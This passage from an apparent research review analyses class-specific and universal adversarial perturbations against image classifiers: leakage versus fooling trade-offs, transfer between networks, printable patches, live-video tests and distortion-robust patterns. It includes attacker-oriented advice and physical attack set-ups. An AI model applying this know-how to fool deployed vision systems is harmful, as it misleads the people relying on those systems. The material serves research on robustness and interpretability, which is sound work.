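On CIFAR-10, a straight line between the α trade-off curve's points at α = 0.5 and α = 1 gives about 33% leakage at 87.6% fooling. The version with only *L_2* leaks 35% at that fooling rate, so removing *L_1*, the term that lowers the original label's logit, may have much the same effect as lowering α. The cross-entropy version leaks 49% at 85.9% fooling, where the line gives only about 30%. Cross-entropy therefore seems to make the attack less selective on CIFAR-10, not just more aggressive. The comparison is rough because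 the α series may cover different class pairs.

On ImageNet, cross-entropy caused slightly less spill-over than *L_2* alone, at a similar fooling ratio, so the advantage of clamping the loss is much less clear there.

### The number of training images

Benz and colleagues also limited the number of training images per class, keeping the number of iterations fixed. The results are in per cent:

| Images per class | ImageNet fooling | ImageNet leakage | CIFAR-10 fooling | CIFAR-10 leakage |
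|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.0 | 2.9 | 46.7 | 18.4 |
| 100 | 64.0 | 4.3 | 60.2 | 20.3 |
| 250 | 86.0 | 12.5 | 73.9 | 22.7 |
| 500 | 94.0 | 19.0 | 80.9 | 27.6 |
| 1,000 | 96.0 | 17.7 | 83.2 | 27.8 |

A pattern made with less data fools fewer images from the source class, but it also fools fewer from other classes (leakage). On ImageNet, going from 1,000 images per class to 50 roughly halved the fooling rate on the source class and cut leakage to a sixth. If all classes are equally common, that means about 58 unintended errors for each intended one, instead of 184. On CIFAR-10, leakage fell by only a third.

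The number of classes may explain this difference. With a limit of 50 images per class, ImageNet provides 50 source images and nearly 50,000 others, enough for the search to learn which predictions to preserve. CIFAR-10 provides at most 450 non-source images under the same limit, so the search has too few examples of both the predictions it should change and those it should preserve.

On CIFAR-10, raising α worked better than cutting the training data. The attack with α = 2 in the earlier series fooled 70.8% of source images with 15.3% leakage, while the attack with the default α and 100 training images per class fooled fewer source images and had more leakage. An attacker who wants less leakage should therefore raise α and keep all the training images.

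CD-UAP also worked with less data. When Zhang and colleagues used 100 images per class to attack ResNet-50 on aircraft, accuracy fell by 52.0 points on aircraft and 14.6 on other images. With the full training set, it fell by 65.3 and 16.8 points. The gap between the two drops was 11 points narrower with less data because the attack weakened much more on aircraft than on other images.

### The number of source classes

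An attack on more classes has more images to fool and fewer to protect. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of source classes on CIFAR-100 and found that CD-UAP worked best with up to 10 classes or more than 90, and was less selective in between. With more than 90, the attack is almost universal, and half of each batch is devoted to the few classes it should not affect. Near the middle, one pattern has to separate two large and varied groups, which is probably harder.

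Their separate tests on small groups show that the attack weakens well before a group reaches ten classes. The next table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the accuracy drop on source classes and the drop on non-source classes. "Mixed" groups contain classes chosen by their position in the dataset's list, regardless of meaning.

| Source classes | Groups tested | VGG-19 | ResNet-56 |
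|---|---|---|---|
| 5, one superclass | 20 | 32.6 | 34.2 |
| 5, mixed | 2 | 32.0 | 28.9 |
| 10, two superclasses | 10 | 23.8 | 26.4 |
| 10, mixed | 2 | 21.1 | 19.4 |
| About 20, mixed | 2 | 14.4 | 12.9 |

Zhang and colleagues found that attacks on two superclasses worked less well than attacks on one, and concluded that more variation among the source classes makes the task harder. But adding a second superclass also doubles the number of source classes. In the table, going from five classes to ten narrows the gap by 8 to 11 points, whether or not the classes are related. With the same number of classes, related groups do 1 to 7 points better than mixed ones. The number of classes seems to matter more than how similar they are, though there are only two mixed groups of each size.

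The individual pairs of superclasses give mixed support for the role of variation. CIFAR-100 has two vehicle superclasses, and attacking them together narrowed the gap by less than 3 points compared with the average of attacking each alone. Fish and aquatic mammals also seem closely related, yet attacking them together narrowed the gap by more than 8 points on both networks.

### Several source classes and one target

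Benz and colleagues extended DTA to send three source classes to one target on ImageNet. One pattern, for example, was meant to make networks classify wigs, photocopiers and flagpoles as castles. Averaged over four such groups, the attack had 69.5% fooling and 27.8% leakage on VGG-16, 67.2% and 28.7% on ResNet-50, and 68.5% and 26.3% on MobileNet-V2. With one source class, fooling averaged about 75% and leakage about 16% over all networks, although the class pairs were different.

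Benz and colleagues attribute the difference to the added complexity of several source classes. A more specific explanation, suggested by the linear account, is that the pattern has to lower three source logits within the same budget, so it may have to rely more on raising the target's logit, which also pushes other images towards the target.

For an attacker who wants three source classes mislabelled, attacking them together disturbs more images overall than attacking one class, but it can produce more intended errors per leak. If all classes are equally common, three source classes supply three times as many images to fool, and the published rates work out at 127 to 142 leaks for each intended error, compared with about 213 for DTA with one source class. Benz and colleagues also tried sending several source classes to several targets, with limited success in preliminary tests.

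### Why some classes are harder

Some sets of classes are much harder to attack than others of the same size. Across the 20 CIFAR-100 superclasses, the gap ranged from 13 to 58 points on VGG-19 and from 7 to 55 on ResNet-56. The four easiest superclasses were the same on both networks, in the same order: natural outdoor scenes, large man-made outdoor objects, household furniture and large carnivores. Flowers, people and insects were the three hardest on both. This agreement suggests that the differences come mainly from the images and categories rather than the network.

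Benz and colleagues attributed their success with traffic signs to how little images of the same sign vary. Variation does not explain the CIFAR-100 results well. The easiest group, natural outdoor scenes, includes clouds, forests, mountains and seas, which hardly look alike, while the hardest group contains only five kinds of flower.

VGG-19 labelled 76.4% of flowers correctly before the attack, so its accuracy could have fallen by much more than the 33.8 points Zhang and colleagues measured. Low starting accuracy therefore does not explain the result for flowers either. It may explain part of the result for people, where accuracy started at only 52.2%.

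The logits for flowers may also start further above those of other classes, so a pattern has to use more of its budget to overcome the difference. Testing this would require comparing each class's logits before the attack with the gap the attack achieves. Measuring how much the images within each class differ could similarly test the explanation based on variation.

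## What the perturbations show about decision boundaries

A class-wide pattern pushes nearly all images of one class across a decision boundary, so its size and appearance may reveal something about that boundary. In 2019 Akhtar and colleagues used LUTA this way and called it a tool for network "autopsy". They measured how large a pattern had to be to move one class into another, recorded the labels the network gave along the way, and examined what the patterns looked like.

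### Distances between five classes

The researchers ran LUTA without its budget on MobileNet-V2, using five ImageNet vehicle classes with 965 training images each. They searched for perturbations that would make the model label images of each class as each of the others. Each search stopped when the model gave 95% of the source images the target label, and the researchers repeated it three times for each pair.

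They read the Euclidean norm of the final pattern as a distance. It stands for how far the source images have to travel to enter the target's region, the part of image space where the network gives the target label, and stay there. The average norms were:

| Source | To space shuttle | To steam locomotive | To airship | To school bus | To lifeboat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle | – | 4,364 | 4,118 | 4,679 | 5,039 |
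| Steam locomotive | 5,407 | – | 4,955 | 5,845 | 5,680 |
| Airship | 3,586 | 3,993 | – | 3,930 | 3,938 |
| School bus | 7,449 | 6,323 | 6,587 | – | 5,977 |
| Lifeboat | 5,290 | 5,173 | 5,122 | 5,691 | – |

Although no budget limits their size, these patterns are not enormous. Six of the 20 average Euclidean norms are below 4,500, the limit in the ordinary LUTA attacks. The largest average, for school bus to space shuttle, corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 19 out of 255 on a 224-by-224-pixel image.

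The norms depend strongly on direction. Moving school buses to "space shuttle" took a pattern with a norm of 7,449, while moving space shuttles to "school bus" took 4,679. An ordinary distance between two regions would be the same both ways, but these norms can differ because the search has to move 95% of the source images, including those far from the boundary. Suppose the images of two classes lie along a line, with the boundary at zero. Class A's images are between 1 and 3 units to the left, and class B's are between 1 and 8 units to the right. A shift of about 3 moves class A across, but class B needs nearly 8, even though the nearest images in both classes are 1 unit from the boundary.

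Akhtar and colleagues attribute the numbers to the shapes of the decision regions. They suggest that the airship region is a compact "blob", so most airship images move together towards other classes. In their view, the school bus region is relatively flat and spread out, and lies farther from "space shuttle" than from "lifeboat".

### What the norm measures

The table's row and column averages show that the source class matters far more than the target class. The last two columns below correct for a gap in the data, which is explained after the table.

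| Class | Average norm as source | Average norm as target | Fitted source effect | Fitted target effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airship | 3,862 | 5,195 | −1,372 | −305 |
| Space shuttle | 4,550 | 5,433 | −574 | +132 |
| Lifeboat | 5,319 | 5,158 | +173 | +44 |
| Steam locomotive | 5,472 | 4,963 | +284 | −123 |
| School bus | 6,584 | 5,036 | +1,489 | +251 |

The average norm ranges from 3,862 to 6,584 across source classes, but only from 4,963 to 5,433 across target classes. Source class alone accounts for about 87% of the variance among the 20 norms. The norm therefore seems to measure mainly how hard it is to move images out of their source class, whatever the target.

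The simple averages are slightly biased because no class can be its own target. The "school bus" column leaves out school buses, the hardest images to move to another class, so its average is too low. The "airship" column leaves out airships, the easiest to move, so its average is too high. Fitting each norm as an overall mean plus a source effect and a target effect corrects this. The source effects then span about 2,860 and the target effects about 560.

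After this correction, "school bus" has the highest target effect of the five, although a widely spread region should be easy to enter. This is weak evidence against the proposed shape, because the fit misses some pairs by as much as 700 and the target effects are no larger than that.

School buses are farther from space shuttles than from lifeboats only when the school bus is the starting class. School buses needed a pattern of 7,449 to be classified as space shuttles and 5,977 to be classified as lifeboats, a difference much larger than the variation between runs. In the other direction, space shuttles needed 4,679 to be classified as school buses, while lifeboats needed 5,691. Correcting for the source effects narrows this second difference but does not reverse it.

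The strong influence of the source does fit the idea that airships move together. It fits other explanations equally well. The network may be more confident about school buses, so that all of them lie deep inside their region, however compact it is. The search itself may also differ between classes:

- LUTA has no term that rewards a small pattern, so the norm is only an upper limit on the size needed. A class with erratic gradients could send the search on a longer route.
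- Part of LUTA's loss protects the other classes. If one source class shares more features with them, its pattern may have to grow larger to avoid disturbing them.
- LUTA normally runs for at least 100 iterations in its second stage. If the probe kept this rule, patterns for easy classes may have gone on growing after they reached 95%.

The three runs show how much the result varies with the random choice of training images, but not how much it varies between networks, because all three used the same MobileNet-V2. All five classes were vehicles, so it is also unclear whether the result for an animal or plant class would fall within the range in the table.

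### Measurements that would separate the readings

A deep, compact class and a spread-out class can need equally large shared perturbations but differ in what each image needs on its own. Suppose the shared perturbation has a norm of 6,000 for both. In the deep, compact class, each image would need 5,500 on its own, and all the images would need to move in nearly the same direction. In the spread-out class, each image would need only 2,000, but the directions would differ, so only a large perturbation would work for all of them. To tell which description fits school buses, researchers could compute the smallest perturbation that sends each bus image to the target class, then compare the lengths and directions.

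Earlier measurements suggest that much of the norm comes from requiring one perturbation to work on many images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a typical ImageNet image is only about 50 from its nearest decision boundary, roughly a hundredth of the norms in the table. But they used a different network and counted any wrong label, which is easier to reach than a chosen one.

Recording the norm at several fooling ratios would also help. If half the school buses changed label at a norm of 3,000 and the rest needed up to 7,000, the class would be spread out along the direction of the pattern. If almost none changed before 6,000, the class would be deep. "Flat" describes curvature, which the norm does not measure. Testing for flatness would require a curvature analysis like those of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and Jetley and colleagues.

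### The labels on the way

As the adversarial pattern grows, the network gives the source images other labels before it gives them the target label. For six source-target pairs, Akhtar and colleagues recorded the most common label at each iteration, excluding the source label. Most of the intermediate labels were also means of transport. The researchers concluded that the network's regions for similar objects lie close together.

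Vehicles make up a small part of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so chance alone would rarely produce such a sequence. But every route was designed to start and end at a vehicle. The sequence might also reflect which classes already had the second-highest logits. If an airship photograph already has a fairly high logit for another aircraft, lowering the airship logit is enough to produce that label, as the shift (−7, 0, 0) did in the linear example. The image would then change label without passing through a wider cluster of vehicle regions.

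Comparing the intermediate labels with the class that had each image's second-highest logit before the attack would test this, as would examining routes between unrelated classes. If the labels on the way from jellyfish to school bus changed from sea animals to vehicles, that would strengthen the case for clusters.

The exceptions occurred with the target "school bus", for which some intermediate labels were unrelated to transport. The 2019 paper presents this as confirmation that the school bus region is widely spread, while in 2021 Akhtar and colleagues wrote more cautiously that it agrees with the hypothesis. Alternatively, a half-finished school bus pattern may contain colours or shapes that the network associates with other objects. The most common label at each step is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

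### Features of the target in the pattern

The patterns looked less like noise when the search had no limit on perturbation size. Akhtar and colleagues let it continue until it fooled the network on every test image of the source class. On VGG-16, the resulting patterns repeated visible features of the target class. In one example, the pattern made the network classify German shepherds as ostriches. Different runs gave different patterns for the same pair of classes, but the target's features appeared in all of them.

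Akhtar and colleagues later reported that these features were more pronounced when the source and target looked less alike. A linear classifier would behave the same way. Its most efficient perturbation points along *w_t − w_s*, where features shared by the two classes cancel out, so the perturbation shows less of the target when the classes are similar.

These images need careful interpretation. The researchers judged the likeness by eye and chose VGG-16 because its patterns were clearer. They found the regularities harder to see in more complex networks. A pattern without a size limit may also simply contain a picture of the target. A network that recognises ostriches should recognise a strong enough image of an ostrich laid over a photograph of a dog, and this would reveal little about the faint patterns used in attacks.

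### An attack designed to explain

In *Attack to Explain Deep Representation*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020) changed the algorithm to make the target's features stand out within a limited perturbation budget. The search looks for one pattern that makes the network give the target label to images of every kind. It has no source class and does not try to preserve the labels of other classes.

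The attacker supplies a network, a target label, 256 ImageNet photographs that exclude the target class, and one further photograph called the seed. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Draw 31 of the 256 photographs, subtract the current pattern from them and from the seed, and clip the pixel values.
2. Compute the gradient of the target label's loss for all 32 images.
3. Scale the other gradients to match the length of the seed's gradient, then give the seed half the weight and the other 31 images the remaining half.
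4. Smooth the result with running averages, much as LUTA does.
5. Try a step in the resulting direction and a step in the opposite direction, and keep whichever gives the target label the higher average probability.
6. Shrink the pattern if its Euclidean norm exceeds the budget.

The search stops when the target's average probability reaches 80%. Changing the seed changes the pattern because the seed has as much influence as the other 31 images combined. Step 5 prevents a noisy batch from misdirecting the search and adds further variety.

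A second algorithm then refines the pattern. It feeds the pattern alone into the network's convolutional layers, which produce many small maps of activity, and averages these into one map. An automatic threshold divides the map into active and inactive areas. The algorithm enlarges the map to the size of the image, multiplies the pattern by 5 in the active areas and sets it to zero elsewhere. The main search then resumes and runs for 300 iterations in total, with a refinement every 50.

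The perturbation was limited to a Euclidean norm of 10 with pixel values from 0 to 1, which equals 2,550 on the scale from 0 to 255. This is well below the 4,500 for the LUTA attacks. The features therefore appear even when the pattern's size is limited, although people can see them clearly only after magnification.

On VGG-16, Jalwana and colleagues obtained patterns with recognisable parts of the target object, and two seeds gave different arrangements. They found similar patterns for two randomly chosen classes on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-V2. When they gave the patterns from one network to other networks as images, those networks also assigned the target label with high confidence.

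They could also influence where the features appeared by covering the same 64-by-64-pixel square in every photograph with a uniform colour. The photographs were then identical in that area, so their gradients reinforced one another there, and parts of a centipede emerged in or near the square.

The refinement step uses only the network's own activity and no built-in model of natural images, which supports the claim that the features come from the network. But the step also deletes every area where the average activity is low. The result therefore shows that the network responds to features people can recognise, but not how much it also responds to what the step removed.

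### Making images with robust classifiers

Akhtar and colleagues also tested whether the method could produce whole images. They attacked a ResNet-50 hardened by adversarial training, following Santurkar and colleagues, who had used an ordinary strong attack on the same classifier. They started from blurred random images instead of photographs. To make these, they reduced pictures of the target class to a quarter of their resolution, fitted a Gaussian distribution to them, drew 256 samples and enlarged the samples. The seed was one of these samples for generating an image, the damaged picture for filling in a missing area, and the sketch for turning a sketch into an image. They used the refinement step only for sketches.

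The results covered three tasks:

| Task | Images | Budget | Measure | New method | Santurkar and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generate an image of a chosen class | 1,000 | 40 | classifier's average confidence | 0.793 | 0.712 |
| Fill in a missing area | 1,000 | 21 | peak signal-to-noise ratio | 22.31 | 20.13 |
| Fill in a missing area | 1,000 | 21 | structural similarity | 0.87 | 0.79 |
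| Fill in a missing area | 1,000 | 21 | perceptual distance (lower is better) | 0.188 | 0.191 |
| Turn a rough sketch into an image | 100 | 60 | classifier's average confidence | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Confidence is a poor measure of image quality here, because the method adjusts the image to raise the confidence of the same classifier that scores it. The results for missing areas are more informative, since they are based on comparing the repaired picture with the original photograph. The difference in signal-to-noise ratio corresponds to roughly 40% less squared error. The two methods were almost equal on the perceptual measure, which compares the pictures using the features of a neural network.

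Akhtar and colleagues attribute the improvement to the explanatory nature of their patterns. The comparison does not isolate that cause, because the two methods also differ in how they search. The tests also have little bearing on ordinary networks. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks need clear information about overall structure and texture, which robust classifiers encode better. They say an ordinary network would need a more sophisticated external mechanism.

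### The case for features people cannot see

The visible patterns led the group to join a dispute about what networks learn. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) had argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary networks rely partly on faint signals in the data that predict the correct label but mean nothing to people. If so, an explanation of such a network cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network.

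Their definitions use a classifier with two labels, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature *f* is any function that turns an image into a number. It is useful if the average of *y · f(x)* is positive, which means it tends to point towards the correct label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image. If the average is 0.5 and the attacker can always lower *y · f(x)* by 0.8, the feature is useful but non-robust, because the attack reduces the average to −0.3 and the feature then tends to point towards the wrong label.

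Ordinary training encourages a network to use any feature that helps it classify images, robust or not. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features carry real information by building a training set that looks mislabelled. They perturbed each image slightly so that an ordinary network gave it a chosen wrong label, then used that label as the correct one. For example, a picture of a dog with an invisible change was labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

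The accuracy on those photographs, in per cent, was:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed images, wrong labels chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed images, wrong labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The last row is the hardest result to dismiss because its labels followed a fixed rule, under which every dog might become "cat" and every cat "deer". A network that learned the visible shape of a dog under the label "cat" would call real dogs cats. Yet the new network reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, so it must have learned something about real cats from the small perturbations on the dogs.

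A companion experiment removed the faint signals. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues started with an unrelated photograph and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activity in the last hidden layer of a hardened network. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way resisted attacks well when tested on photographs that had not been rebuilt like this. When they built the training images with an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance. Vulnerability to attack therefore depends on the features in the data as well as on the training method.

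They also offered a small mathematical model of why ordinary gradients look like noise. In it, two classes follow Gaussian distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The best classifier labels *x* by the sign of *x*ᵀΣ⁻¹μ, so its gradient points along Σ⁻¹μ instead of along μ, the direction between the class means. For example, let μ be (1, 0.1) and let the two coordinates be independent, with variances of 1 and 0.01. Both coordinates separate the classes equally well, because each mean is one standard deviation from zero. But the classifier's weights are 1 and 10, so its gradient points almost entirely along the second coordinate, where the class means are much closer together.

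In this model, adversarial training increases the variances that the classifier assumes, especially the small ones. With a moderate setting (λ = 4 in the theorem), the variances become about 1.46 and 0.31 and the weights about 0.69 and 0.33, so the gradient follows the large, obvious difference more closely. Experiments on hardened networks are consistent with this. According to a summary in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), images that produce similar internal features in a hardened network also look similar to people. Attacking such a network can also add recognisable features of a class to an image.

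### The case for visible features

Jalwana and colleagues find it paradoxical that a network whose features do not match human perception should perform so well on categories that people defined. They argue that a perturbation fitted to one image is poor evidence about the network because it reflects the peculiarities of that image, while a pattern that has to work on many images should reveal more general properties. The patterns they computed from ordinary networks contained recognisable parts of the target, although they used no photographs of it. Earlier researchers had reported such features only in perturbations for hardened networks and had taken this as a sign that ordinary networks are misaligned with human perception.

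This result counters the claim that visible features appear only after adversarial training. It is consistent with the relabelling experiment, because Ilyas and colleagues never claimed that ordinary networks lack robust features. A network can use both the visible shape of an ostrich and a faint signal.

Much of the disagreement arises because "imperceptible" can mean either too faint to notice or meaningless even when amplified. The definition of a non-robust feature concerns only the size of the change that reverses it. In their abstract, Ilyas and colleagues go further and call these features "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". The definition does not justify the "thus", because a faint trace of feathers could be easy to reverse and still look like feathers when amplified. The patterns of Jalwana and colleagues are evidence against inferring that brittle features are incomprehensible,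 but the relabelling experiment is still evidence that faint signals can be enough for classification.

### Later evidence

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes a position between the two. It distinguishes two sources of non-robust features. One is a predictive quirk of the dataset, unrelated to anything a person would use. The other is a small part of a visible feature, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which an attacker can alter easily. The paper argues that features of the second kind can explain much of the weakness of convolutional networks. If this is right, a class-wide pattern could repeat hundreds of small, faint fragments of the target and look like the target only when they accumulate.

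Work on ordinary perturbations gives this view some support. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) shows that recognisable features emerge when the incomplete information in separate perturbations is combined. The paper then uses pixel-level outlines to separate these features from the rest of the perturbations. The recognisable parts made much stronger attacks than the rest, even though they covered a smaller area and had a smaller norm. This addresses the main gap in the work of Jalwana and colleagues, who showed that visible features were present but did not compare their effect with that of the remaining pattern.

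In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) examined whether the small perturbations in the relabelling experiment might contain faint traces of robust features, which the new network could learn. He found that such traces could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy with randomly chosen labels. This weakens the evidence in the middle row of the table more than the evidence in the last row, where the labels follow a fixed rule. Under that rule, the robust features of the original image consistently point to the wrong class, so the traces have to overcome a strong opposing signal.

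*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) raises another objection, about what "useful" should mean. The non-robust datasets come from networks trained with labels. If the features in them were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. The paper concludes that non-robust features fall short of this. A feature could fail this stricter test and still help a network with the labels it was trained on, which is all the 2019 definition requires.

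Some adversarial examples seem to involve no useful features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that exploit errors of one classifier instead of properties of the data. They did not transfer to other networks, and a new network could not learn to classify real images from them. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist and claim only that non-robust features are one cause of adversarial vulnerability. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes the two causes and uses the term "adversarial bugs" for samples that exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights.

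A perturbation that uses features of the data follows a direction that also separates real classes, as Jetley and colleagues found for the curved directions in their networks. An adversarial bug may reveal only an irregularity in the decision boundary near a few images. Class-wide patterns are more likely to use features, because they have to work on many images that the search never used. The explanatory patterns offer more direct evidence that they use features, because other networks recognise the same target with high confidence, which a blind spot in one network's weights would not cause.

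## Other networks, physical tests and hardened models

If class-wide patterns use features that many networks share, a pattern computed on one network should also work on another. This matters to an attacker who cannot get the target network's weights and has to compute the pattern on a substitute.

### Transfer between networks

Zhang and colleagues tested this with CD-UAP, the untargeted attack, using aircraft as the source classes. They computed one pattern on each of four ImageNet networks and tested it on all four. In the table, the first figure is the drop in accuracy on aircraft, the second is the drop on all other classes, and the gap between them is in brackets, all in percentage points. The table gives only the gap for patterns tested on the network they were computed on.

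| Pattern computed on | Tested on VGG-16 | Tested on VGG-19 | Tested on ResNet-50 | Tested on ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | (51.6) | 40.0 / 14.1 (25.9) | 2.0 / 1.6 (0.4) | 0.7 / 0.0 (0.7) |
| VGG-19 | 47.3 / 16.4 (30.9) | (54.8) | 7.3 / 5.5 (1.8) | 5.3 / 0.9 (4.4) |
| ResNet-50 | 47.3 / 22.1 (25.3) | 40.7 / 16.8 (23.9) | (48.5) | 20.7 / 6.9 (13.8) |
| ResNet-152 | 54.7 / 25.4 (29.3) | 48.7 / 23.9 (24.8) | 34.7 / 15.2 (19.5) | (62.6) |

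Patterns from one VGG network work on the other, and patterns from the ResNets work on both VGG networks. Patterns from the VGG networks have almost no effect on the ResNets. The VGG-16 pattern lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on aircraft by only 2 points, or three of the 150 test images.

Even patterns that transfer lose much of their selectivity, and none kept more than 56% of the gap it had on its own network. The loss is mostly due to a weaker effect on aircraft. On the VGG networks, transferred patterns lowered accuracy on other classes by 14 to 25 points, which is about as much as a white-box attack or more, but lowered accuracy on aircraft by much less than a white-box attack. This is probably because the search protects other classes through many small corrections that depend on one network's gradients. Those corrections may not carry over to a second network, although the broad features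 that disturb aircraft do.

The exact drops are uncertain because the paper lists, beside each result, the clean accuracy of the network that supplied the pattern, not of the network under test. If Zhang and colleagues also calculated the drops from that figure, the VGG-16 pattern really lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 8.0 points on aircraft and 6.1 on other classes. One reason to suspect this is that, as printed, the same pattern lowered ResNet-152's accuracy by 0.02 points on nearly 50,000 images of other classes, which is very little for a pattern with a budget of 15. Measured from ResNet-152's own clean accuracy, the drop would be 6.7 points. The gaps would change by less than 3 points in every case, so the conclusions about selectivity hold either way.

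Zhang and colleagues do not explain the difference between the two directions. VGG networks may be easier to fool with a pattern computed from another network, as the patterns that Gupta and colleagues computed from ResNet-50 also suggest. Patterns for VGG networks resemble random noise, while those for ResNets have some visible structure, though people cannot interpret it.

This experiment tested only aircraft, which were the easiest group to attack selectively on three of the four networks. A group such as space objects, where the gap on VGG-16 was only 1.5 points, would have little selectivity to transfer. The attack was also untargeted. A targeted attack faces a stricter test, because the second network has to give source images the label the attacker chose. Akhtar and colleagues mention that LUTA could be extended for attackers who don't have the network's weights.

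### Vision transformers

All four networks in that experiment are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the image. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into squares and computes how strongly each square should influence the others. In *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Xu and Singh (2022) attacked one such network, ViT, with universal patterns built to keep working when slightly distorted. They scored each pattern by the share of its randomly distorted copies that still changed the network's label on more than 60% of images.

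When the attacker had access to the weights, ViT was no harder to attack than the convolutional networks, with scores of 88.5% on ViT and 86.4% on Inception-v3. Attacks were much weaker when transferred to a different network. Patterns from Inception-v3 scored 65.2% on MobileNet but 35.1% on ViT, and patterns from ViT scored 41.2% on Inception-v3 and 32.4% on MobileNet.

These patterns had no source class, so they show only that one fixed pattern can disturb a transformer's predictions in general. A selective attack must also leave most predictions unchanged. CD-UAP lost about half its selectivity when transferred between convolutional networks of similar design, so a selective pattern may well lose more when transferred to a transformer. Neither experiment included networks that match images with text.

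The tissue-class patterns of Wang and colleagues (2025) and the multi-label patterns of Mahmood and Elhamifar (2025) are newer attacks that do restrict the source.

### Printed images and live video

In a physical attack, the pattern has to work after being printed, lit and captured by a camera, and each of these steps can change pixel values by more than the pattern does. Akhtar and colleagues printed images containing a LUTA pattern and showed the prints to a webcam while a network labelled the live picture. They printed in colour and did nothing else to strengthen the images. They consider this test harder than an earlier one by Kurakin and colleagues, who photographed printed images with a mobile phone and gave the cropped photographs to a classifier.

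In 2019, Akhtar and colleagues described the patterns as "surprisingly effective" in this test. In the extended paper, they call the patterns "reasonably effective" and add that the network still gave the target label after slight rotations of the print. Neither paper's main text gives a success rate or a leakage figure for the test, so the result shows that the attack can work but not how often it does.

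The set-up also makes selectivity unnecessary, because whoever prints the pattern on a picture of an ostrich has already chosen which class to attack. To measure leakage, the researchers would have to print the same pattern on pictures of other classes, such as jellyfish and buses, and count how many the network gives the target label.

Their video test is closer to a class-wide attack. They added one fixed pattern to live video from a mobile phone camera, and VGG-16 classified a coffee mug as a ping-pong ball. They report the network's confidence for every 50th frame of a randomly chosen clip, and say that the pattern fooled the network on all frames as the imaging conditions varied.

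In this test, the researchers added the pattern to the video after recording, so it reached the network undistorted. The test shows that a pattern computed in advance from photographs can work on a real object seen from changing angles, with one addition per frame, but not that an attacker could introduce the pattern from outside the device. Consecutive frames are nearly alike, so a clip with hundreds of frames is much weaker evidence than hundreds of separate photographs.

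The published description covers only the mug and does not report leakage. The researchers could easily measure leakage with this set-up by leaving the pattern running, pointing the phone at other objects and counting how many the classifier labels as ping-pong balls.

### A patch in the scene

An attacker who cannot access the video signal can put something in front of the camera. Benz and colleagues adapted DTA to produce a printable round patch that can be placed beside an object. The patch changes only the pixels inside its circle, but it can change them to any colour, without the limit of 15 out of 255, and people can easily see it.

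They computed patches for VGG-16 and three pairs of ImageNet classes. The first two columns of figures show their results in per cent. The last column gives the number of leaks per intended error if all 1,000 classes are equally common.

| Source and target | Fooling ratio | Leakage | Leaks per intended error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer to hummingbird | 80.0 | 42.7 | 533 |
| Screwdriver to go-kart | 92.0 | 44.9 | 487 |
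| Coffee mug to chocolate sauce | 96.0 | 41.6 | 432 |

The patch fools about as many source images as the best ordinary DTA patterns, but its leakage is more than twice the 16% average for DTA on ImageNet. With as few as four or five equally common classes, leaks outnumber intended errors. Concentrating the change in one place seems to make the attack strong but less selective. A bright, detailed picture of something like a hummingbird probably raises the target's logit whatever else is in the image.

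These figures appear to come from adding the patch digitally to ImageNet images. The physical evidence is a set of photographs in which the printed patch changes the label of the source object but not that of an object from another class. A single unaffected object is weak evidence of selectivity, because even at 42 to 45% leakage, an object from another class would not be given the target label more than half the time.

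The leakage matters less if the attacker can choose where the patch goes, because a patch taped to one hammer affects only pictures of that hammer. If the patch were left on a workbench where the camera sees many tools in turn, the network would also mistake more than two in five of the other objects for a hummingbird.

Leakage matters most for an attack like the camera sticker of Li, Schmidt and Kolter, which affects every picture the camera takes.

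### Patterns that shift and turn

Xu and Singh studied how distortions affect a universal pattern, since a sticker on a lens can sit slightly crooked and the weather can change its contrast. In their model, the attacker does not know the images in advance and can only add a pattern to them, and that pattern may be rotated, shifted, stretched or brightened before it reaches the network.

Ordinary universal patterns were fragile under random distortion. In the hardest test on Inception-v3, Xu and Singh combined rotations of up to 10 degrees, shifts of up to 2 pixels and small changes in scale, shear, contrast and brightness. An ordinary pattern fooled the network on 95.5% of images before distortion but on an average of 13.6% afterward, and none of the distorted copies passed 60%.

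Their method, RobustUAP, computes the pattern on distorted copies of itself. It works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of images and a random sample of distortions.
2. Estimate the share of distorted copies that fool the network on enough of the batch.
3. If this share is too low, change the pattern by small gradient steps that raise the average loss over all combinations of image and distortion, and repeat until the share is high enough.
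4. Bring the pattern back within the budget and move to the next batch.
5. After each pass through the training images, estimate the share on the whole set, and stop once it is high enough.

A standard bound sets the sample size. To estimate a share to within ψ with probability at least 1 − φ, the method needs *n* ≥ ln(2/φ) / (2ψ²) distortions, which is 738 when ψ and φ are both 0.05. Xu and Singh claim this guarantee for random noise but not for rotations and the other realistic distortions, which do not meet the bound's assumptions.

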